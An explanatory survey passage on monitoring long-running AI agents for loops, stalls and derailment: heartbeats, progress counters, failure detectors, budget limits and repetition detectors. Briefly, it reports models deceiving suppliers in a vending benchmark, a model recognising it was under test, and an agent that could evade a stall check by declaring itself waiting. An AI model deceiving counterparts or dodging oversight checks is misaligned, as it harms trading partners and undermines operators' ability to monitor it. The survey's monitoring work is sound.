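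In one of Wu's incidents, an agent accidentally changed its own instructions by writing a note. After dealing with an alert, it wrote "task complete" in a file named HEARTBEAT.md. The harness used that filename for a control file, and any text in it made the harness tell the model to answer with a fixed acknowledgment if nothing needed attention. Another program removed that acknowledgment from all outgoing messages. Although each program was working as designed, the model answered every message with the acknowledgment for 13 hours, and the user received nothing.

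Researchers sometimes call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that errors in a model's earlier output make further errors more likely. These cases are consistent with self-conditioning but don't prove it. An agent might repeat a mistake because it reads the mistake in its context, or because the model lacks some ability and would make the same mistake with a clean history. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2025) lists both as possible causes of error propagation, its term for an agent repeating an error despite negative feedback. A fair test would give one model two histories of equal length, one with its errors and one with the errors corrected, and compare what it does next.

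### Early habits that lock in

An agent can get stuck without making an obvious mistake if it settles on an early pattern or assumption and doesn't adjust it as evidence comes in. Luo and colleagues call this in-context locking. In their tests, agents have to discover hidden rules by experiment. One test involves letters on a grid that affect a score, another transforms sequences of letters, and a third involves breeding alien organisms that carry three copies of each gene. Human participants averaged 26.5 points, and the best of the five models averaged 14.3.

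In one run of the breeding test, DeepSeek-V3 locked into a cycle that it repeated for dozens of steps. It crossed a blue organism with a white one, wrote a note, looked up the offspring and then crossed another blue and white pair. In one cross, 14 of 24 fertilizations failed, and the agent's note listed these deaths as something to investigate. The agent then ran another blue-white cross and wrote a nearly identical note with the same item on its list.

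The agent wrote in both notes that the results "confirm incomplete dominance or co-dominance", but blue was completely dominant over white in this simulation. The agent had recorded a wrong guess as a finding, and it kept running experiments that could not properly test that guess. Someone skimming its log would have seen regular experiments, tidy notes and a plan for the next step.

Luo and colleagues also measured how uncertain another model, GLM-4.5, was about each next token. Its uncertainty generally fell as a run went on, with a small rise at the end. This is consistent with locking, but also with an agent that had learned the format of its tools and was writing more routine text.

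They also argue that agents struggle mainly because the tasks are long. In the grid test, GLM-4.5's score fell from 34.4% with one hidden rule to 5.6% in a longer version with five. But the score is the share of rules found, so finding the same number gives a lower score when there are more to find. On average, the agent found 0.34 of a rule per run with one hidden rule, and about 0.28 with two, three, four or five. It seems to find one rule or none and then stop making progress, rather than gradually lose ability.

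Allowing more steps did not reliably help. When all five rules applied, GLM-4.5 averaged 7.3 points on the grid test with a limit of 125 steps and 6.6 with a limit of 150. In the breeding test, it did best with the lowest limit, 25 steps.

### Two agents that fed each other

When two agents talk to each other, one agent's output becomes the other's context. The "eternal transcendence" message from the office shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) came from such an exchange. Claudius reported to the AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, through a shared chat channel, and staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find the two had been chatting all night.

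In the exchange that Anthropic published, Cash declared an "ultimate final achievement" after 12 hours and 47 minutes. Claudius called this "the absolute pinnacle of achievement", quoted Cash's phrases back with check marks beside them, and added its own "ultimate final confirmation". Each reply endorsed the previous message and went a little further, so the other agent had a grander claim to endorse next. The excerpt contains no customer's message or sales record that might have brought either agent back to business.

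Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic says Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots. A second copy of a model is a weak check on the first because it is likely to find the same things plausible. During ordinary business, Cash approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful.

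Firmer instructions eventually stopped the overnight conversations. Anthropic did not run the same pair with two different models, so we can't tell from this case how much the shared model contributed. In Vending-Bench, the second agent correctly reported that the goods were missing, but the first agent drew the wrong conclusion.

### Whether longer runs decay more

If agents derail because their context gets too full, an operator could watch how full it is and step in before it reaches the limit. For each model, Backlund and Petersson compared the average day sales stopped with the average day its 30,000-token context filled up.

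| Model | Sales stopped (day) | Context full (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

They found a correlation of only 0.167 and concluded that a growing context could not be the whole explanation. But the correlation rises to 0.81 when a single model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, is excluded.

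The timing is better evidence that the agents didn't fail simply because their context filled up. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context had filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its own was full. Once full, the context stayed the same size because new messages pushed out the oldest, so growth can't directly explain a failure weeks later. Context size may still play some part, since agents with more context did worse when the researchers tried three sizes with GPT-4o mini. Losing old messages could also do harm long after the context first fills.

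A larger study of coding agents did find a link with length. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 914 failed attempts to fix bugs in open-source Python projects. In each attempt, the agent found and edited at least half of the functions that needed changing, but its final fix was wrong. In 39.7% of these failures, the agent reached the right code and then lost its own progress. The researchers call this "coherence collapse", and it took two forms.

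In confused thrashing, an agent edits the right file at least three times, but none of those edits survives in the final version. In one example, GPT-5 had to correct how the web framework Django read two-digit years. Its editing tool required it to quote the text it wanted to replace. After two edits, GPT-5 quoted text that those edits had already removed, so its next two attempts failed. It then gave up on the file, and its final fix changed an unrelated file.

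In the other form, an agent comes close to the right fix and then spoils it. Qwen3-32B wrote a fix for a different Django bug that matched the official one exactly. Fourteen steps later it made the same fix again, but replaced a larger block of code and deleted a line the program needed. Kim and colleagues found five cases with an exact match, and when they restored those fixes, all five passed the full set of tests.

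The two forms differ sharply in how they relate to the length of a run:

| Share of failures | Shortest quarter of runs | Longest quarter of runs |
|---|---|---|
| All coherence collapse | 21.7% | 63.7% |
| Confused thrashing | 10.5% | 52.9% |
| Correct or nearly correct fix, then spoiled | about 10–11% | about 10–11% |

Thrashing accounts for almost all of the increase. Kim and colleagues note that these agents probably ran longer because they were thrashing, so the increase doesn't show that longer runs cause thrashing. The definition also contributes, since a very short run has little room for three edits. Of the two, thrashing is closer to what a zombie agent does because it involves sustained work that produces nothing lasting, whereas a single careless edit can spoil a good fix.

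The two studies are compatible, partly because Kim and colleagues counted steps, while Backlund and Petersson looked at how full the context was. Suppose each step carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an unrecoverable mistake. After 100 steps, 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%, of runs will have made one. After 1,000 steps, about 63% will have. In this example, longer runs fail more often even though every step is equally risky and the amount of text in the context has no effect.

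Spoiled fixes do not fit this model, because a constant risk per step would make them more common in longer runs. The risk may instead arise when an agent has a good fix and keeps editing. The typical gap between the good edit and the damaging one was only six steps. A high step count is a reason to look more closely at a run, but a short run with plenty of context left can still have gone wrong.

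### Current models on Vending-Bench 2

Newer models do much better at running the simulated business. In the second version of the test, *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs the business for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end. Epoch AI, a research organization, notes that this version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads the leaderboard with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs, which made both versions, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

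The leaderboard doesn't report how many runs derailed, but its margins of error can rule some out. GPT-6 Astra's average has a margin of ±$1,074. If one of its five runs had ended with no more than the starting $500, the margin would have been at least $3,750, whether it represents a standard error or a standard deviation. The same reasoning applies to the other four models in the top five, so none of the five can have had a run that collapsed early and never recovered, as many runs did in 2025.

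A late collapse would be harder to see, because an agent that traded well for ten months and then did nothing would still have most of its money. In the original test, o3-mini's average worth rose at first and then levelled off as it stopped using its tools, a pattern that the final balance alone would not show.

Andon Labs now reports a different kind of problem. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it found that all three models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments. The deception served the goal of making money, so these agents were not zombies.

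Claude Fable 5.2 suspected all year that it was taking a test and recalled details from the Vending-Bench paper, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item based on a post by Andon Labs. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and a customer's complaint was an exam question. It missed wholesale discounts by placing only small orders, and it finished twelfth. Its suspicion was correct and its work still made sense, so this was not a derailment either. But a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in a real shop, which limits what these results can show about agents at work.

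## Telling slow, waiting and stuck agents apart

When an agent has delivered nothing for ten minutes, its operator has to decide whether to keep waiting, answer a pending question or restart it. The easiest evidence to collect comes from signals that can be checked without reading the agent's text, such as whether heartbeats still arrive and whether counters still rise. Engineers have used such signals for decades to detect crashed computers on a network, and the theory behind them shows what an operator can and can't infer from a missing signal.

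### Why a timeout cannot prove that a process is dead

A timeout is a rule such as "if nothing arrives within 60 seconds, treat the process as dead". It proves that the process is dead only if a live process always answers within 60 seconds, and nobody can guarantee that on most real systems.

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) shows how much trouble this causes when several processes must all settle on the same value. Databases face this consensus problem when each holds part of a transaction and all must either keep it or discard it. The paper assumes that every message eventually arrives, exactly once, but sets no limit on how long a message takes or how slowly a process runs. Under these conditions, no protocol can guarantee a decision if even one process might stop without notice.

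The other processes have no safe way to handle a silent one. They may wait forever if it is dead, but if they go ahead without it, it may only be slow, and its message might have changed the decision.

A state of the system is open if either decision is still possible. Fischer and colleagues show that every such protocol has at least one open starting state. They also show that for any open state and any waiting message, some order of events delivers the message and leaves the system open. An unlucky sequence of delays can repeat this step indefinitely, so that every message arrives and every process keeps running, but none ever decides.

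The processes in this model have no synchronized clocks, so they cannot use timeouts. With a clock alone, they still could not determine whether a process had died, because a late message looks the same as a missing one until it arrives. Fischer and colleagues called for more realistic assumptions about timing and less strict requirements for a solution; they did not conclude that real systems can never reach agreement.

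Realistic timing assumptions are hard to make for agents, so any timeout is a guess about how long healthy work takes. A model call may take three seconds or several minutes, depending on the length of the answer and the load on the provider, and a tool call may run a test suite for half an hour.

### Suspicion that can be withdrawn

In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Chandra and Toueg accepted that guesses about which processes have crashed will sometimes be wrong, and asked how good the guesses need to be. They give each process a failure detector that lists the processes it suspects of having crashed. The detector may add a live process by mistake and remove it later.

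A failure detector can be judged by two properties. Completeness means it eventually suspects the processes that crash, and accuracy limits how often it suspects live ones. A detector can trivially achieve completeness alone by suspecting every process, or accuracy alone by suspecting none. Consensus requires only a fairly weak combination of the two if a majority of processes stay up. Each crashed process must eventually be suspected permanently by at least one live process, and at least one live process must eventually be free of suspicion.

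In practice, a detector can approach this by adjusting its timeouts. Every process regularly sends a message that it is alive. If a process's message is late, the detector adds the process to its list of suspected failures. If the message then arrives, the detector removes the process from the list and allows it more time in future. On a network with no limit on delays, the detector could keep suspecting live processes forever, but on many real systems the timeout eventually becomes long enough.

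Chandra and Toueg also designed their consensus algorithms to limit the harm a bad detector can do. Constant errors may keep the processes from ever reaching a decision, but will never lead them to conflicting ones. An older system called Isis instead forced every suspected process to crash, so even a mistaken suspicion became correct. An operator who kills every silent agent does the same thing and loses the work of any that were only slow.

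A restart can also repeat work, because an agent may have sent a payment or started a build just before its reply went missing. *LoopSkill* (2026) describes a control system for coding agents that doesn't take a missing response as evidence that the action failed. After losing output, the system continues from its saved record of the original request, and it never creates a replacement just because the output is gone. It limits its attempts at repair and then leaves unresolved tasks blocked, which can use up a short time budget.

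### Graded suspicion

Some responses require more certainty than others, so a detector can report a level of suspicion and let whoever uses it decide how to respond. *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a master program that hands out jobs to workers. At a low level of suspicion, the master stops sending a worker new jobs. At a moderate level, it gives the worker's unfinished jobs to others. It removes the worker and releases its resources only when suspicion is high.

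Their detector records when recent heartbeats arrived and calculates the mean and spread of the gaps between them. From these it estimates the probability, P, that a heartbeat would arrive even later than the current moment. The level of suspicion is

φ = −log₁₀ P

A φ of 1 means roughly a 10% chance that a suspicion at that point would be wrong, a φ of 2 means 1%, and a φ of 3 means 0.1%. If heartbeats have arrived every 10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, φ reaches 1 about 12.6 seconds after the last heartbeat, 2 after 14.7 seconds and 3 after 16.2 seconds. φ would climb faster on a steadier connection.

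These probabilities assume that the gaps follow a normal distribution, and the researchers' own test shows how wrong that assumption can be. For a week, a computer in Switzerland sent about ten heartbeats a second to one in Japan, nearly 6 million in total. Neither computer failed, so every suspicion was a mistake. About 0.4% of the heartbeats never arrived, and the longest run of losses lasted about two minutes. The rate of mistakes dropped sharply between thresholds of 8 and 12, because a single lost heartbeat no longer raised an alarm at the higher thresholds. According to the formula, a suspicion at a threshold of 8 should be wrong about once in 100 million times, yet one lost heartbeat was still enough to trigger it. φ is useful for ranking suspicions, but an operator has to learn from experience how often each level is wrong.

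The same problem would probably be worse if someone applied the formula to the time an agent takes for each step. Most steps take seconds and a few take many minutes, so these times are far from normally distributed.

The method is still in use. Apache Pekko, a toolkit for building distributed software, includes it as *PhiAccrualFailureDetector* and lets operators set the threshold. *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?* (Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini, 2026) compared 13 detectors on a network of real machines, replaying the same recorded traffic to most of them and running the rest live. No detector was best in every case. When detection could take up to half a second, one called 2W did best in 12 of 16 combinations of conditions and accuracy measures. It keeps a short history of arrivals to react to sudden changes and a long one to track what is normal. With stricter time limits, the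 best detector varied more.

Differences of a fraction of a second matter little when an agent's steps take seconds or minutes. The larger problem is that these detectors check only for crashes, so they miss gray failures. A heartbeat can distinguish a slow agent from a stuck one only if it carries some information about the work.

### Adding progress to the heartbeat

The Agent Status Protocol, a reporting format proposed by Gosmar and colleagues, is a useful worked specification because it covers each step of the setup. But it is still a draft (version 0.1, October 16, 2026) that no standards body has endorsed, and its rules on progress and outside observation are optional. It gives no measurements of how often the rules raise false alarms, and Gosmar and colleagues suggest a first trial with two or three agents.

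A separate thread can keep sending heartbeats after an agent's main loop hangs. ClevAgent's *Why Your AI Agent Health Check Is Lying to You* therefore recommends sending the heartbeat from inside the loop, after the line that does the work, so that heartbeats stop when a request hangs. The draft also recommends sending them from the main loop.

This creates a problem during long model calls. Under the draft, each agent declares a heartbeat interval between 1 and 300 seconds when it registers, and the server marks it unreachable if nothing arrives within 2.5 intervals. With a 10-second interval, the limit is 25 seconds, so if the heartbeat due at 10 seconds is lost, the one due at 20 seconds still has 5 seconds to arrive. But if the agent's loop waits through a 60-second model call without sending heartbeats, the server would mark it unreachable even though it is still working. Declaring the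 maximum interval would avoid this, but the server would then take 12.5 minutes to notice a real crash. It is better for the loop to wait in short slices and send a heartbeat between them.

Any new message from the agent clears the unreachable mark, much as a late message clears a suspicion in Chandra and Toueg's scheme. The mark needs to be reversible because this rule will produce false alarms. A two-minute network outage, like the longest one between Switzerland and Japan, would cause a healthy agent to be marked unreachable.

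The agent also includes the counter of completed steps, called progressSeq in the draft, in every heartbeat. It declares how long the counter may stay unchanged during a task in a field called stallAfterSec. If the counter stays unchanged for longer, the server marks the agent as stalled until a heartbeat carries a higher number.

A counter can also stop for a good reason, which the agent should declare. The draft provides two ways to do this. An activity code such as "model-call", "media-generation" or "waiting-peer" shows a person looking at the dashboard why a step is taking so long, but it does not affect the stall rule. A task state such as "input-required", "awaiting-approval", "delegated" or "queued" does affect the rule, because the server does not count these waits as stalls. The harness should set such a state itself when it sends the request for approval. If the model could set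 it by announcing that it was waiting, a confused agent could exempt itself from the check.

Limits should fit the kind of work. An agent that drafts emails may have stalled if it hasn't completed a step in two minutes, while one that generates 3D models may need far longer for a single tool call. A sensible stall limit is longer than the timeout on the slowest permitted tool, so that the harness can cancel the call and let the agent continue. Gosmar and colleagues recommend setting limits per agent and, where useful, per type of task. The message format only partly supports this, because an agent can set a maximum duration for each task when the task starts, but declares its stall limit only once, when it registers.

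Finally, some component other than the agent has to judge the agent's state. In the draft, only the server can mark an agent unreachable or stalled. A supervisor that runs the agent's process can report a crash, which overrides the agent's last report about itself until the agent sends a new one. Another agent can also report that its calls to the agent keep timing out. The server shows that report beside the agent's self-reported health without replacing it, so an operator can see that the two disagree. The server can also send a request to an address the agent provides. If the agent answers but has stopped sending heartbeats, the fault is probably in its reporting.

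A program that monitors agents from outside should report only what it can detect. By following a conversation between agents, it can detect whose turn it is to speak. If that agent stays silent, the program can't determine whether a slow call is still running or the agent is stuck. Gosmar and colleagues advise leaving such states blank instead of guessing. Agents that exist only for the length of one request still need an outside reporter, because no process is running between requests to send a heartbeat.

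### Four agents under the same rules

Suppose four agents each declare a 10-second heartbeat and a 120-second stall limit, and each completes a step at time zero. Then the first agent's process dies, the second calls a tool that never returns, the third asks a person to approve a purchase, and the fourth repeats one failing tool call every 4 seconds.

| Agent | Heartbeats | Progress counter | Task state | What the server reports |
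|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | None | Unknown | Last known state, marked as stale | Unreachable at 25 seconds |
| Blocked | Every 10 seconds | Stands still | Working | Stalled at about 120 seconds |
| Awaiting approval | Every 10 seconds | Stands still | Awaiting approval | No alarm |
| Repeating a call | Every 10 seconds | Rises at least every 4 seconds | Working | No alarm |

The table's result for the blocked agent depends on heartbeats continuing during the tool call, either because the loop waits in slices or because a separate thread sends them. If the loop alone sent heartbeats and the call froze it, the server would report the agent as unreachable at 25 seconds, just like the dead one. An operator would learn of the problem sooner but know less about its cause.

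The third agent is healthy, and the rules correctly don't flag it. If nobody ever answers its request, the stall rule will never flag it, but the task would eventually time out if it had a maximum duration.

The fourth agent is the zombie, and it passes every check. It completes 900 tool calls an hour, or 30 in the time the counter would have to stand still to trigger an alarm. A stall limit short enough to catch it would have to be under 4 seconds, and would also trigger alarms for nearly every healthy agent during ordinary model calls. The counter is working as specified, since each call does finish. Heartbeats, counters and stall limits can show that an agent is completing steps, but not that those steps bring the task any closer to its end.

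A counter that rose only when the task advanced would catch the fourth agent. Some tasks have a suitable measure, such as the number of tests that pass or invoices that reach the accounting system. Most don't, so someone or something has to look at what the agent is doing.

Token counts provide a little information without anyone having to read the text. ClevAgent recommends sending the token count with each heartbeat and treating a jump to 10 or 100 times the usual figure as a sign of a loop. This rule could catch an agent that retries as fast as it can, but an agent that repeats itself at an ordinary working pace, with one call every 4 seconds, may use about as many tokens as a productive one. ClevAgent gives no test results for the rule.

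### Limits on steps, time and spending

Hard limits on steps or spending reduce the losses when no other check catches the fourth agent. At 3 cents per pass through its loop, the agent would spend $216 on 7,200 calls if left alone for an eight-hour night. A limit of 200 steps would end the run after about 13 minutes, and a budget of $5 would end it after about 11.

It makes sense to set step, time and spending limits together, because each misses some failures. A step limit doesn't stop a single call that never returns. A fast loop can run up a large bill before a time limit expires. A cheap loop can send a customer the same email 400 times without reaching a spending limit.

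Most toolkits for building agents include a step limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* lists LangChain's max_iterations, CrewAI's max_iter, LangGraph's recursion limit and the maximum number of turns in OpenAI's Agents SDK, which raises an error when a run exceeds that maximum. But developers can leave these limits out, switch them off or apply them to the wrong part of the program.

Limits on nested loops also multiply. If a workflow may try a task 10 times, each try allows 25 turns, and each turn allows 4 attempts at a valid reply, a single request can lead to 1,000 model calls. One budget for the whole request, including any helper agents, prevents this.

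The harness, the program around the model, has to enforce that budget. Steinder and Franke argue that models cannot be depended on to find and fix their own mistakes, so an agent cannot guarantee a limit on its own costs. Writing "stop after 20 attempts" in the prompt does not enforce the limit, because the model may lose count or the harness may drop the instruction when it shortens the context.

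### Loops with no guaranteed exit

*When Agents Do Not Stop*, published in July 2026 by Hou, Wang and colleagues, looked for agent projects that lack an effective limit. Their tool, IAL-Scan (IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop"), examines source code without running it. They applied it to 6,549 GitHub projects written in Python with one or more of eight common toolkits.

Searching the code for loops would miss many cases, because the toolkit often creates the loop. A developer may register a tool in one file and connect two steps of a workflow in another, and the toolkit then passes control back and forth between them. IAL-Scan therefore describes each project's model calls, tool calls, stored data and limits in a common format, and connects them in a graph that includes the links the toolkit adds. It then looks for cycles that can repeatedly reach a costly action or keep adding to stored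 data, and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle.

A loop has no real limit if only the model can end it. In the bisheng project, a loop calls the model again for as long as the model asks for another web search. The model will usually stop asking, but nothing in the code makes it stop. In a virtual-assistant project from NVIDIA, when the model's reply is empty or malformed, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the history and tries again, with no cap on the number of tries. Each failed attempt also costs more than the last because the history keeps growing.

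The scan found 340 candidates in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 filtered these down to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects. They grouped the confirmed loops by how they arise:

| Kind of loop | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected result | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 |
| Conversations between agents with no limit on turns | 14 |
| Cycles in a workflow | 9 |
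| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 |
| Other feedback, such as delegation to another agent | 5 |

In all six false alarms, the loop had a limit that was hard to find in the code. One project, for example, relied on its toolkit's default of three iterations. Writing the limit next to the loop would help a human reviewer as much as it would help the scanner.

The 47 projects are about 0.7% of those scanned, but the true share is probably higher. When the researchers checked places that two other methods had flagged in the same 264 projects, they found seven unbounded loops that IAL-Scan had missed. They did not run those methods on the other 6,285 projects. The filtering was also inconsistent, keeping only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed cases in two repeat runs with the same model. These figures count loops that could run without end, and the study does not measure how often any of them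 did.

The researchers recommend that developers set a turn or step limit on every run, a cap and a timeout on every retry, and a maximum size for the message history. They excluded agents that make no progress for reasons not visible in the code. For example, a loop capped at 100 passes counts as bounded even if an agent uses all 100 on the same failed edit.

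## Detecting repeated text, repeated actions and disorder

Simple rules that compare an agent's steps with one another can catch it making the same failed edit over and over, without any information about the task. The strictest rules match only exact copies, and looser ones match similar wording or meaning. Looser rules catch more loops, but they also flag more agents that repeat themselves for a good reason.

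### Exact copies in text

A harness can check a reply for loops while the model is still writing it. One method counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens:

1. After each new token, take the latest n tokens as one n-gram.
2. Add one to the count for that n-gram.
3. Raise an alarm if the count reaches a limit, m.

Pipis and colleagues used a rule of this kind to classify finished responses, with n = 30 and m = 20. In live use, the alarm would take longer if the repeated passage were longer. If a model repeats a ten-token phrase, the same 30 tokens will have appeared 20 times after about 220 tokens. If it repeats a 200-token paragraph, this takes about 3,800 tokens. A lower m gives an earlier alarm but flags ordinary formatting more often.

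A program can also calculate the share of n-grams that are distinct. Five copies of a 20-token sentence contain 97 runs of four tokens, but only 20 distinct ones, a share of 21%. In ordinary prose, nearly all runs of four tokens are distinct.

The compression ratio measures repetition without requiring a choice of n. It is the text's original size divided by its size after compression with a tool such as gzip. Because gzip replaces a repeated passage with a short reference to an earlier copy, 50 copies of a paragraph take up little more space than one, and the ratio is high. But gzip only finds copies within the previous 32 kilobytes, or roughly 8,000 tokens of English, so it misses longer cycles. It also compresses short texts poorly whatever they contain, so an operator should compare texts of similar length. An unusually low ratio can also be a warning, since random characters compress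 less well than prose, but ordinary words in a meaningless order may not stand out.

Correct output can fail all of these tests. For example, 1/7 written to 1,000 decimal places repeats the digits 142857 throughout. Tables, code and lists of similar file names also repeat a lot. A checker can apply higher limits to such passages, but if it skipped them it would miss real loops, which Chen and Wang often found in tables and lists.

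### Identical tool calls

Agents often get stuck across many replies, each of which looks fine alone. The simplest rule for this compares each tool call with the previous one:

1. Write the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format.
2. If they match the previous call, add one to the streak. Otherwise, start again at one.
3. Act when the streak reaches a limit.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, describe a harness with two limits on repeated calls. After five identical calls in a row, it adds a reminder to change approach, worded differently for calls that keep failing and for calls that return a result the agent already has. After eight identical failing calls, it ends the run. The arguments must match byte for byte, so the count restarts each time an agent reads the next page of a long file. The researchers kept this detector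 on in every experiment, so their results don't show how much it helps.

OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, treats an agent as stuck when it takes the same action four times in a row and gets the same result each time, according to *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026).

Rules that count only consecutive identical calls can miss a simple loop. They would miss the Gemini-CLI agent that kept rereading a file and retrying a bad edit, because each edit came between two reads. A sliding window catches this pattern. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that computes a short code, or hash, from each call's tool name and arguments. It compares the hashes of the last 20 calls and catches a loop within three repetitions.

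SNAGLINE, an open-source monitor for agents, raises an alarm when it finds three matching actions within 12 steps. In the sequence read, edit, read, edit, read, it would raise the alarm at the fifth call. It also has an optional check for cycles of two to six steps. A formula in Roitman's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) raises an alarm at the first repeat.

A sensitive setting does less harm if the response is only a reminder. *RADAgent* (2026), which describes a system for processing DNA-sequencing data, reports 14 reminders in six sessions, 12 of which ended the loop. The system's simple, fixed steps never triggered a reminder.

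In a joint test on cybersecurity tasks, government AI institutes measured how often agents repeat tool calls. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) counted a sample as repetitive if the agent called the same tool with identical arguments for at least three consecutive turns. Of the two anonymous models, Model F did this in 12.4% of samples and Model E in 28.9%. In one sample, an agent typed "HEAD NORTH" into a terminal session three times.

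Model E still solved more tasks. On InterCode, a set of 79 security puzzles, its average success rate was 67.5%, compared with 56.5% for Model F. Model F abandoned about 40% of its failed runs, while Model E abandoned fewer than 10%. A model that gives up early has less chance to repeat itself, so the repetition rate partly reflects persistence. Even so, Model E tended to score close to zero on puzzles where it made many calls but few different ones.

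### Comparing results as well as calls

An agent that is waiting for a program to finish may make the same call many times and learn something new each time. Chen, Singh and colleagues therefore give each step a fingerprint that combines the call and its result:

xₜ = (callₜ, resultₜ)

Step t is a repeat if its call xₜ equals xᵢ for any earlier step i. The calls are converted to a standard format before the comparison, so differences in spacing don't matter.

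Checking the results of repeated calls, as well as the calls themselves, makes a large difference. When Qwen3-8B was tested on CodeGym, a set of artificial tasks that require many tool calls, 29.9% of its repeated calls returned new information. After the model was trained to avoid loops, it repeated itself far less, and 69.8% of the remaining repeats returned new information. If a rule checks only the calls, a larger share of its alarms may therefore be false on a better agent.

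A single repeat is weak evidence that a run will fail. Across six Qwen3 and Gemini models, Chen, Singh and colleagues found that 59.5% of runs with at least one repeat failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. Stopping every run of that model at the first repeat would have ended more runs that would have succeeded (52%) than runs that would have failed. The figures don't show that repeats cause failure, because a hard task can lead to both.

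Repeats become more common when a harness shortens the agent's history. Qwen3-8B repeated itself in 29.0% of runs with its full history and in 57.3% when the harness summarized anything beyond 4,096 tokens. Removing the record of the latest call from each of 300 shortened histories raised the chance that the agent would make that call again from 3.3% to 48.8%. A detector should therefore keep its fingerprints outside the agent's context, where summarizing can't erase them.

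Some of these repeats are necessary. In one setup that Fan and colleagues tested, the harness replaces old tool output with an instruction to reread the file or rerun the command if the agent needs the text. A fingerprint rule would flag the agent for following that instruction. The harness could clear a fingerprint whenever it removes the matching result, but it would then miss an agent that keeps rereading the same file after each removal.

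Exact comparison can also miss repeated failures, because an error message that includes the time or a request number looks new each time. SNAGLINE tells users to leave timestamps and retry counters out of an action's signature, and the same precaution makes sense for results.

### Word overlap between reasoning steps

An agent may vary its calls while giving the same reasons for them. Seah and colleagues tested for this with Jaccard similarity, which for words is usually

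J = (different words that appear in both texts) ÷ (different words that appear in either text)

Reasoning was counted as stagnant if consecutive steps had a word overlap above 75%, measured as the number of words they shared divided by the number of different words across both. Suppose two steps each use 20 different words. If they share 18, the overlap is 18/22, or 82%. If they share 17, it is 17/23, or 74%, so replacing three of the 20 words is enough to bring the overlap below the limit.

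Model F met this definition in 3.6% of samples and Model E in 55.3%. Model E made three identical calls in a row in only 28.9% of samples, so in at least 26.4% it must have restated its reasoning without repeating a call that often. Some of those runs may have been healthy. For example, an agent trying a list of passwords might write nearly the same sentence before each attempt.

The measure also ignores word order, so "The test passed but the build failed" and "the build passed but the test failed" score 100% when compared, even though they report opposite results.

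A high score doesn't explain why an agent is stuck. In one example, an agent wrote on two consecutive turns that it was giving up because the system did not respond to tool calls. Both messages contained the text of a call to a tool for giving up. The agent was repeating itself, but the cause may have been a problem with how its calls reached the harness.

### Distance between drafts

Embeddings make it possible to compare meaning instead of wording. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, and gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The distance between two consecutive drafts is

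dₜ = 1 − cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁)

where eₜ is the vector for draft t and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Identical drafts have a distance of 0.

Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested this on a pair of agents, a writer and a critic, that revise an answer for up to six rounds. The rule ends the loop after two successive distances below 0.06. For the question "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?", it worked as follows:

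| Round | Words in draft | Distance from previous draft | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | None yet | Continue |
| 2 | 82 | 0.144 | Continue |
| 3 | 110 | 0.027 | Continue |
| 4 | 162 | 0.007 | Stop |

The last draft was 52 words longer than the one before it, yet the distance between them was close to zero. The distance can therefore be small even after a large addition. It may also be small after a brief but important correction, such as a new figure or an added "not".

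On 60 test questions, the rule used 38% fewer tokens than six full rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. But a fixed limit of three rounds used 53% fewer, also with no detectable loss. Keeping the first draft used 86% fewer, and its average quality score was slightly higher than after six rounds (0.700 compared with 0.670). The questions were short and factual and needed little revision, so the rule might be more useful for longer pieces of writing.

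The threshold was also not very selective, since 80% of the distances in the test fell below 0.06. A settled draft was not necessarily the best one. If Shrivastava could have picked the highest-scoring round for each question, the average score would have been 0.785.

A small distance shows that a draft has stopped changing, which can mean that the work is finished or that the writer is stuck. A loop that only revises text should stop in either case. An agent with other work left to do also needs a check of whether the draft meets its requirements.

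### Entropy of tool use

An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by jumping from tool to tool without a plan. The entropy of its tool use shows how evenly it spreads its recent calls over different tools:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of recent calls that went to a given tool, and the sum covers every tool in the window. With four calls to one tool and one to another, H = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.50. The result is in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

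| Five calls | Entropy in nats | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
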